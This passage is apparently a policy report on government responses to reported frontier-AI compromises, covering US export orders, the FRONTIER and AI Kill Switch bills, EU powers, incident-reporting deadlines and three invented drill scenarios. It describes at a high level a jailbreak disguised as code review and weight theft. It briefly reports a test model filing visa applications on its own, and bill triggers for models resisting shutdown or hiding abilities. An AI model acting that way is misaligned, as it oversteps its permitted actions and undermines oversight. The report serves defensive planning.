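The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed that rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The new regulation restricts exports of chips to overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It therefore controls the hardware, so BIS doesn't have to claim that renting a chip over the internet is an export. BIS published the regulation and invited comments for 60 days while it was already in force, so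 the agency can act quickly without a private letter, at least once it knows what it wants to control.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the June order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the export statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

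The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether the order was lawful. If the government issues another short order, it could again restore the model before a judge has time to rule.

Export orders are also unusually hard to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act normally allows someone harmed by a federal decision to ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or badly reasoned, and it requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from both provisions. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, called a similar exemption in an earlier statute unnecessary and urged Congress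 to repeal it.

The exemption doesn't remove the comment period that section 4817 requires, and it doesn't stop a company from claiming that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows that judges will question a national security measure. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge temporarily blocked the "supply chain risk" label long before her August ruling, and said at a July hearing that the government's position seemed to conflict with the First Amendment. Those measures rested on different powers, so the ruling has little bearing on export law. But a developer that could show an export order was retaliation for its opinions would have a similar argument.

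### A voluntary scheme and what followed

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June gave officials no power to withdraw a model. It told agencies to design the voluntary pre-release scheme by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA would run classified tests. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence for developing or distributing a model.

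Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence. The Commerce Department relied on an older statute, so this didn't formally contradict the voluntary scheme, but it changed what "voluntary" meant to other developers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme and the June letter together amount to licensing without a vote in Congress. Another developer's statement on 26 June gives this some support. It said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The developer might have agreed anyway, but refusing must have looked risky after 12 June, and a request gives a developer no order to appeal against.

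The lack of legal criteria also mattered when Anthropic tried to get its models back. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a WIRED report that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of the company's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Officials later settled for less, and no rule required them to explain the original demand or the change.

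### Two bills on emergency orders

Members of Congress have proposed powers written for AI. Neither of the two bills below appears to have become law.

The July 2026 FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify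 the order, and could then go to court.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk that a model will help someone develop a weapon counts only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Amazon's jailbreak would not meet that test if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The government would have had to show that the technique could unlock more.

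*The FRONTIER Act* (full text, Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would also make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors with access to their records and systems. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, and an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This would let a government have a doubtful report checked before acting on it.

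The bill leaves a large gap because a future Secretary could avoid its hearing and 45-day limit by citing the ground Lutnick's letter gave, diversion to foreign military intelligence. Federal officials would have to use the bill's process only when restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could slow a model down, limit who can use it or shut it off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The bill text from Rep. Lieu's office, *AI Kill Switch Act*, requires a report to Congress on each order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary would then have five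 days to answer, and the company would have 60 days to seek court review. On the reconsideration timetable, Anthropic would have had a decision by about 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned.

However, the bill is poorly suited to unconfirmed reports of a compromise. Its triggers include a model causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, resisting a shutdown, or hiding its abilities. Those are mostly failures of the model itself, and an intruder who quietly copied the weights might not set off any of them.

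### The EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, its term for models such as Fable 5 that can do many kinds of task. The European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91. Its AI Office can test the model under Article 92, with outside experts if necessary, when the documents aren't enough or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

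Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026, so the Commission couldn't have used them in June. Its November 2025 proposal to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI did not change this date.

The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for this harsher measure. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases, when it must be heard as soon as possible afterwards. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June. That is far too slow for a jailbreak that is spreading, so in the most important cases a timely response would depend on how readily the Commission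 used the exception.

Britain set up AISI without statutory powers, and the institute tests models with developers' permission. This has given it good access. But if a developer declined to withdraw a model, AISI couldn't order the withdrawal, and ministers would have to find an older law that applied.

| Power | Evidence required | Who decides | Is the company heard? | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
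|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion | Commerce Department | No right to a hearing first | Until another letter changes it | Courts, but on narrow grounds |
| US executive order of 2 June | None, as it creates no power to withdraw a model | Developers choose whether to take part | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A preliminary determination, then a written finding, of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, beforehand unless too urgent | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | A quick hearing, then federal courts |
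| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk reduction, "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | European Commission | Yes, normally for ten working days | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| Britain | No power specific to frontier models | Ministers and AISI can ask | Through negotiation | As long as the developer agrees | Not applicable |

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

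California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't let state officials take a model offline over an unconfirmed report. They require developers to report serious incidents to the state, which could give a government better evidence than rumours.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
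| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cyber-security breach | The Commission's AI Office |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

What a developer has to report matters as much as the deadline, which looks much stricter in New York than in California. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would have no duty under that clause to tell the state. The EU's code, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, counts the theft itself as a breach and gives them five days to report it. California also doesn't require developers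 to report an ordinary jailbreak unless it contributes to serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act would drop the condition about injury and require developers to report any theft of weights to the Commerce Department. It would also bar states from imposing their own reporting duties for catastrophic risks, a clause aimed at California, New York and Illinois. Federal officials would hear of more thefts, but states could no longer set shorter reporting deadlines.

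## What should a government do in the first hours and days?

In the first hours, a government should save the evidence, show it to people who can test it, and start the measures that do little harm if the report is false. It should suspend the model only after a senior official has put in writing what the suspension would stop. A developer can usually take the early steps itself, so officials can ask for most of them without using legal powers. But officials need to know whom to contact. The Australian government took nine days to pass OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach to the people who coordinate such responses.

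### The measures, from cheapest to costliest

| Measure | Main drawback | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | Storage, and some loss of customers' privacy | Nothing directly, but later checks depend on it | Any compromise |
| Tell the developer in confidence | May expose the source or alert an insider | Whatever the developer can fix by itself | Anything the developer can't find or fix |
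| Watch or block suspect accounts | A few customers lose service | Unauthorised access and distillation, if these are the right accounts | A jailbreak that many people know |
| Tighten a safeguard | The model refuses more harmless requests | A known jailbreak | New jailbreaks, or an intruder using a version with fewer safeguards |
| Restrict a feature or user group | That group loses some of its work | A jailbreak that needs the feature, or intruders in one access programme | The same misuse through other features or groups |
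| Suspend the model | Every user loses it | A live jailbreak, an intruder, further distillation, harm from a tampered model | A stolen copy or a finished imitation |
| Secure the weights and warn likely targets | Anything from an afternoon's work to days of disruption and publicity | A theft in progress, and some of the harm from a finished one | Misuse of the hosted model |

The last measure is hard to rank because its drawbacks vary so much. Changing the passwords that protect the weights is quick, but moving the weights to new servers might interrupt the service, and a warning to every bank in the country would soon become public.

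Watching a suspect account shows investigators what the intruder is after, but gives the intruder more time with the model. Blocking the account ends the misuse, but alerts the intruder. A day of watching may be worthwhile if the intruder is using a public model with its safeguards intact, but probably isn't for a model like Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

Officials are most likely to overlook the measures in the middle of the table. In June 2026, Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all cyber-security work to the older model for a week, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. This might not have stopped Amazon's technique, since a request to fix a codebase looks like ordinary programming. Sending all programming requests to the older model would have been safer but more disruptive, though less so than a worldwide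 shutdown.

Developers can work out such options in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to make a decision tree for each AI system that shows what they can isolate without breaking the rest, and the consequences of doing nothing. If a government had such a tree for each frontier model, it could ask for a specific restriction on the first day.

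### A procedure with deadlines

The deadlines below are judgments based on how long checks took in the cases covered earlier. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| Deadline | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the report | Record the report, name the kind of compromise and ask for the logs to be saved | A duty official, on call day and night |
| 4 hours | Show the evidence to technical testers and to named people at the developer | The duty official |
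| 6 hours | Start the measures that do little harm | The developer, at the official's request |
| 24 hours | State in writing what they have found and what they still don't know | The testers and the developer, separately |
| Before any suspension | Write a finding that includes the conditions for restarting the model | A minister or head of department |
| 7 days after a suspension | Renew the order with reasons, or let it lapse | The same minister |
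| 60 days after the order ends | Publish a review | An inspector from outside the department |

A named duty official should receive the report, because otherwise a warning can reach government almost by accident, as Amazon's reportedly did in June. A duty official would have asked Amazon for the prompts that afternoon. The official should also record what kind of compromise the report alleges, since a vague word like "breach" could lead ministers to suspend a model over a theft that suspending it can't stop.

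A government should first preserve the logs, because they may not last. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) calls this "preserve before interpreting" and allots the first six hours to it. Xiyue describes the post as an early proposal, but this part is sound, because the loss of a log, unlike a mistaken theory, can't be corrected later.

The government should show the developer the evidence within hours, because the developer holds most of the information that could confirm or refute the report. Under international health rules, WHO must similarly seek verification from the country concerned before acting on an outside report. The government's testers should work separately from the developer so that a mistake by one doesn't mislead the other.

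The least harmful measures can start before anyone has results, because their action thresholds are so low that almost any serious report will pass. A suspension has a much higher threshold, so it needs a finding that answers a few questions:

- How likely is the compromise, and on what evidence?
- How much harm would a suspension prevent?
- Why won't a smaller measure do?
- Who will lose the model, and what can they use instead?
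- What would allow the model to return?

One page should be enough. A minister who has to fill it in may notice that the report concerns an account the developer has already closed. The page also gives the developer something specific to answer. In June, one of the reasons officials gave was the need to harden the government's own systems, which Anthropic could do nothing about.

The order lapses after seven days so that a suspension can't continue by default. A renewal should cite evidence that was not in the original finding, or explain why nobody could have obtained any. Otherwise, officials could renew the order every week on the original finding alone.

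The restart conditions depend on the kind of compromise. After unauthorised access, the developer should close the accounts involved, replace the stolen credentials and find out how the intruder got in before restarting. After tampering, the running weights should match a copy that the developer knows is clean. After distillation, the developer should be able to detect and limit the kind of mass querying that the imitator used. If the weights have already been stolen, lifting the suspension should not depend on recovering them, because that may never happen.

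After a jailbreak, a new safeguard should block the reported technique and close variants that the testers write themselves. This condition needs a numerical threshold. If a variant still worked 3% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of 100 attempts all failing, so 100 failures are fairly good evidence that the success rate is below 3%. The condition shouldn't require developers to show that nobody can jailbreak the model at all, since no developer can show that.

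The review should publish the original finding, the test results and an estimate of what the outage cost, but not working prompts or the identities of secret sources. Inspectors should also review a sample of reports on which the government did nothing. If inspectors review only suspensions, officials will learn about their false alarms but seldom about compromises they missed.

### Should officials tell the developer?

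Officials can usually tell the developer what was reported without exposing the source. The developer needs dates, account names or prompts to search its logs, but it doesn't need to know whether they came from an informant or an intercepted message. Sometimes the details themselves identify the source, perhaps because only three people knew the date. Officials can then ask for a broader search, such as one covering all logins in March when the report concerns a single night.

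Secrecy can also hide weak evidence. Xiyue suggests that officials justify it by naming a specific risk and accept a later review. An official who withholds evidence would then have to write down whom the disclosure might endanger, and couldn't just cite "national security."

The other danger is that the thief works for the developer. If there is a 10% chance that an employee is involved, and a 20% chance that the employee would hear of the inquiry, telling the developer has a 2% chance of warning the thief. That seems a small risk to take for access to the logs. If the report accuses an employee, the chance of involvement might be 70%, which raises the risk of a warning to 14%. In that case, officials should first ask the cloud company to save its own records of what left the developer's storage. Once those are safe, the employee can't destroy all the evidence, and officials can speak to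 one or two people at the developer outside the suspect's team.

Officials can reach a developer quickly only if they already know whom to call. An article in The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that AI developers should meet a country's emergency managers before a crisis. Each developer could name two security contacts and a deputy, and officials could test the phone numbers twice a year.

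### Do fixed steps slow an urgent response?

The early steps in this procedure overlap, which avoids the delay of finishing each one before starting the next. The developer can block an account while testers are still reading the prompts, and a suspension doesn't have to wait for the 24-hour answers. In June, officials had been talking to Anthropic for at least four hours before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, which was enough time for somebody to write a one-page finding.

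Some compromises leave less time than that. Copying a model's weights can take less than five hours, so a thief might finish while officials are still consulting testers. The developer should therefore have standing permission to cut off a suspicious transfer immediately. If a jailbreak is already helping attackers shut down hospitals, a minister could suspend the model by phone, provided the order expires after 24 hours unless a written finding follows. Officials might abuse this exception, but a one-day outage does far less damage than a 19-day one.

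Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that improvising would take too long in an AI crisis and that governments with options already drafted can act sooner. Saul writes similarly that, in companies, the teams that respond well "aren't faster" but did the dull preparatory work earlier.

Developers may have the opposite complaint. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them, but the concern is fair. A developer should therefore be allowed to say "we don't know yet" in its 24-hour answer. The forum also warns governments that a duty to report incidents does not by itself create the ability to respond to them.

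### What Anthropic and the White House have agreed

When the government lifted the June order, Anthropic published a list of commitments. Besides earlier access to its models, staff to help with tests and quick reports of significant jailbreaks, it promised to:

- let officials test the safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak;
- show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them;
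- set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing;
- work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry;
- create a team that monitors the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

These commitments would speed up the testing of a jailbreak, because testers who already know the model and have computing power available could start within the hour. The commitments help much less with a suspected theft, which they don't mention. Nearly all the information also flows from Anthropic to the government, and officials have made no commitment to show the company the evidence against it.

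It isn't clear how voluntary the commitments were. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for promises to detect and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Either way, the commitments apply to only one company, and no law appears to require it to keep them.

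Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare* cites a Politico report from 18 June that the White House and Anthropic were drafting a broader framework for judging AI security risks and deciding when the government should intervene. That would be close to the written finding proposed here. But both were parties to a dispute and had an interest in how it would be judged under the rules, and the same rules would apply to other developers.

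The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework may or may not have grown out of the draft Politico described. Customers and foreign governments can't check whether officials are following an unpublished framework, though it might still guide those officials well enough.

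The administration has since concentrated on getting developers to report. On 29 September, it published an accord of voluntary commitments on "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded that reporting such incidents to the government was "not optional". The task force named no penalty for companies that fail to report (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

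The task force formally began work on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This system could give the procedure the named recipient it needs. It would be more useful if it also accepted reports from outsiders, since Amazon's warning was about another company's model.

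### Published plans for an AI emergency

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (the Commerce Department's standards agency), NSA and CISA published the closest official match to this procedure, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers, including preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before resuming, notifying the government and telling the public. The agencies also want developers to run drills, score the severity of incidents and accept reports from outsiders.

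However, the guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. It excludes incidents caused primarily by an attacker's instructions, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak or a theft of weights by a person. Developers could reuse most of the practices for a compromise, but the guidance doesn't address when a government should order a suspension.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described plans for two sets of recommendations, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunctions. It classed stolen models as attacks and distillation that produces an uncensored model as misuse. A report of "Chinese access" could belong to either, which is another reason for one official to receive all reports and decide who handles them. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection, information sharing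 and the division of responsibilities as future work.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers define in advance what counts as an incident and notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, then strengthen defences against a repeat. This scheme relies on the developer to discover the incident, so a government would need additional measures to handle a report that the developer denies. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime for AI, which would give legal force to the White House's "not optional".

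RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a model that escapes human control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, also find no working criteria for when a national incident should become an international one. China at least has a general structure to build on. Its emergency law has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a national standards committee has adopted them for AI.

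*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments plan for what they would need to be able to do across many different AI crises, instead of trying to predict the most likely one. In a pilot, the researchers rated government capabilities against a range of severe scenarios. Mobilising institutions was among the most widely useful capabilities, but it decided the outcome in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed model decided the outcome in 32%, more than any other capability they rated. These results fit a procedure that always begins with coordination and keeps suspension in reserve. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they say the ranking is tentative.

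Governments also need to practice the procedure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries partly on whether they have run emergency exercises involving AI since 2024 and reviewed real incidents. An exercise could use reports like the three invented ones below.

### A narrow jailbreak

At 9 am, a security company tells the duty official that a frontier model will write attacks on one kind of web software if the user presents the request as a code review. The company hands over the prompts it used and says it has told nobody else. By 10 am, the developer and the government's testers both have the prompts.

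The technique works on 14 of the testers' first 20 attempts, so the report is true. By evening, two weaker models have produced the same attacks on easy targets, and none of the models has succeeded on a hard one. The developer tightens its filter for this kind of request. Some customers complain that the model now refuses to review their code.

The minister's office asks whether to suspend the model anyway. Suppose the jailbreak would have done 100 units of harm and the filter prevents 90 of them. A suspension could prevent at most the other 10, but would itself do 20 units of harm. The official therefore answers no, even though the report is true, and records the answer.

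Testers keep trying variants for a week. If a variant works reliably on hard targets and then appears on a public forum, the official reopens the question that day.

### Suspected foreign access

An allied intelligence service reports that a foreign military is using a restricted cybersecurity model through one of the developer's partners. The ally won't say how it knows. The duty official gives the developer's security chief the partner's name and asks for records of every login in the past month, without mentioning the ally.

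The developer finds three logins from an unexpected country in its logs. It blocks the account within the hour, because the restricted model has few safeguards and the partner's staff can manage without it for a day. Someone then calls the partner, a step that officials skipped after the Illinois water pump failed. Two of the logins came from an engineer at a conference, but nobody can explain the third.

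One unexplained login justifies keeping the account closed and replacing the partner's passwords, but not suspending the model for every other partner or accusing a foreign government. If officials want to raise the matter abroad, they could exchange limited evidence through a private technical channel, as Xiyue recommends, before publicly blaming anyone.

The decision would change if there were similar logins in the logs for ten partners, because the developer could no longer tell which accounts were safe. The minister might then suspend the restricted version, while the public version could stay online. Under the finding, each partner would get the model back as soon as it had confirmed its users, so a slow partner wouldn't delay the others, and foreign partners wouldn't have to wait for American ones.

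### Suspected theft of the weights

At 2 am on a Saturday, a cloud company notices that a large file has been copying from a developer's storage to an unfamiliar server since 12:30. If the file is two terabytes and the connection carries one gigabit per second, the copy will finish just before 5 am. The developer's night engineer has standing permission to cut the connection and does so at 2:15, when about 39% of the file has been copied. If the transfer was a backup, the developer only has to start it again.

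The duty official hears about the transfer at 2:30. Because an employee may have started it, the cloud company saves its own records before anyone contacts the team that runs the storage. By noon, the records show that a file of the same size went to the same server three weeks earlier and that nobody stopped it.

Officials now think there is a 30% chance that somebody has a complete copy of the weights. An adviser proposes suspending the hosted model, but a suspension wouldn't affect the copy. In the earlier worked example, a suspension was justified only if there was at least an 86% chance that the theft was already complete. The hosted model also helps defenders find the flaws that a thief would look for, so the minister leaves it on.

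In the first hours and days, the developer should replace the credentials that protect the weights and reduce the number of people who can access them. Officials should privately warn banks, hospitals and the makers of widely used software that attackers may soon have a capable model without safeguards, and ask them to start by installing overdue patches. The warning should not name a country, because nobody knows who rented the server.

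On Monday, the developer says both files were probably backups sent by a contractor, but the contractor has not answered its phone. Officials lower their estimate to 20% and keep the new security in place. They set the warning to expire after 30 days because they may never learn what was in the first file.
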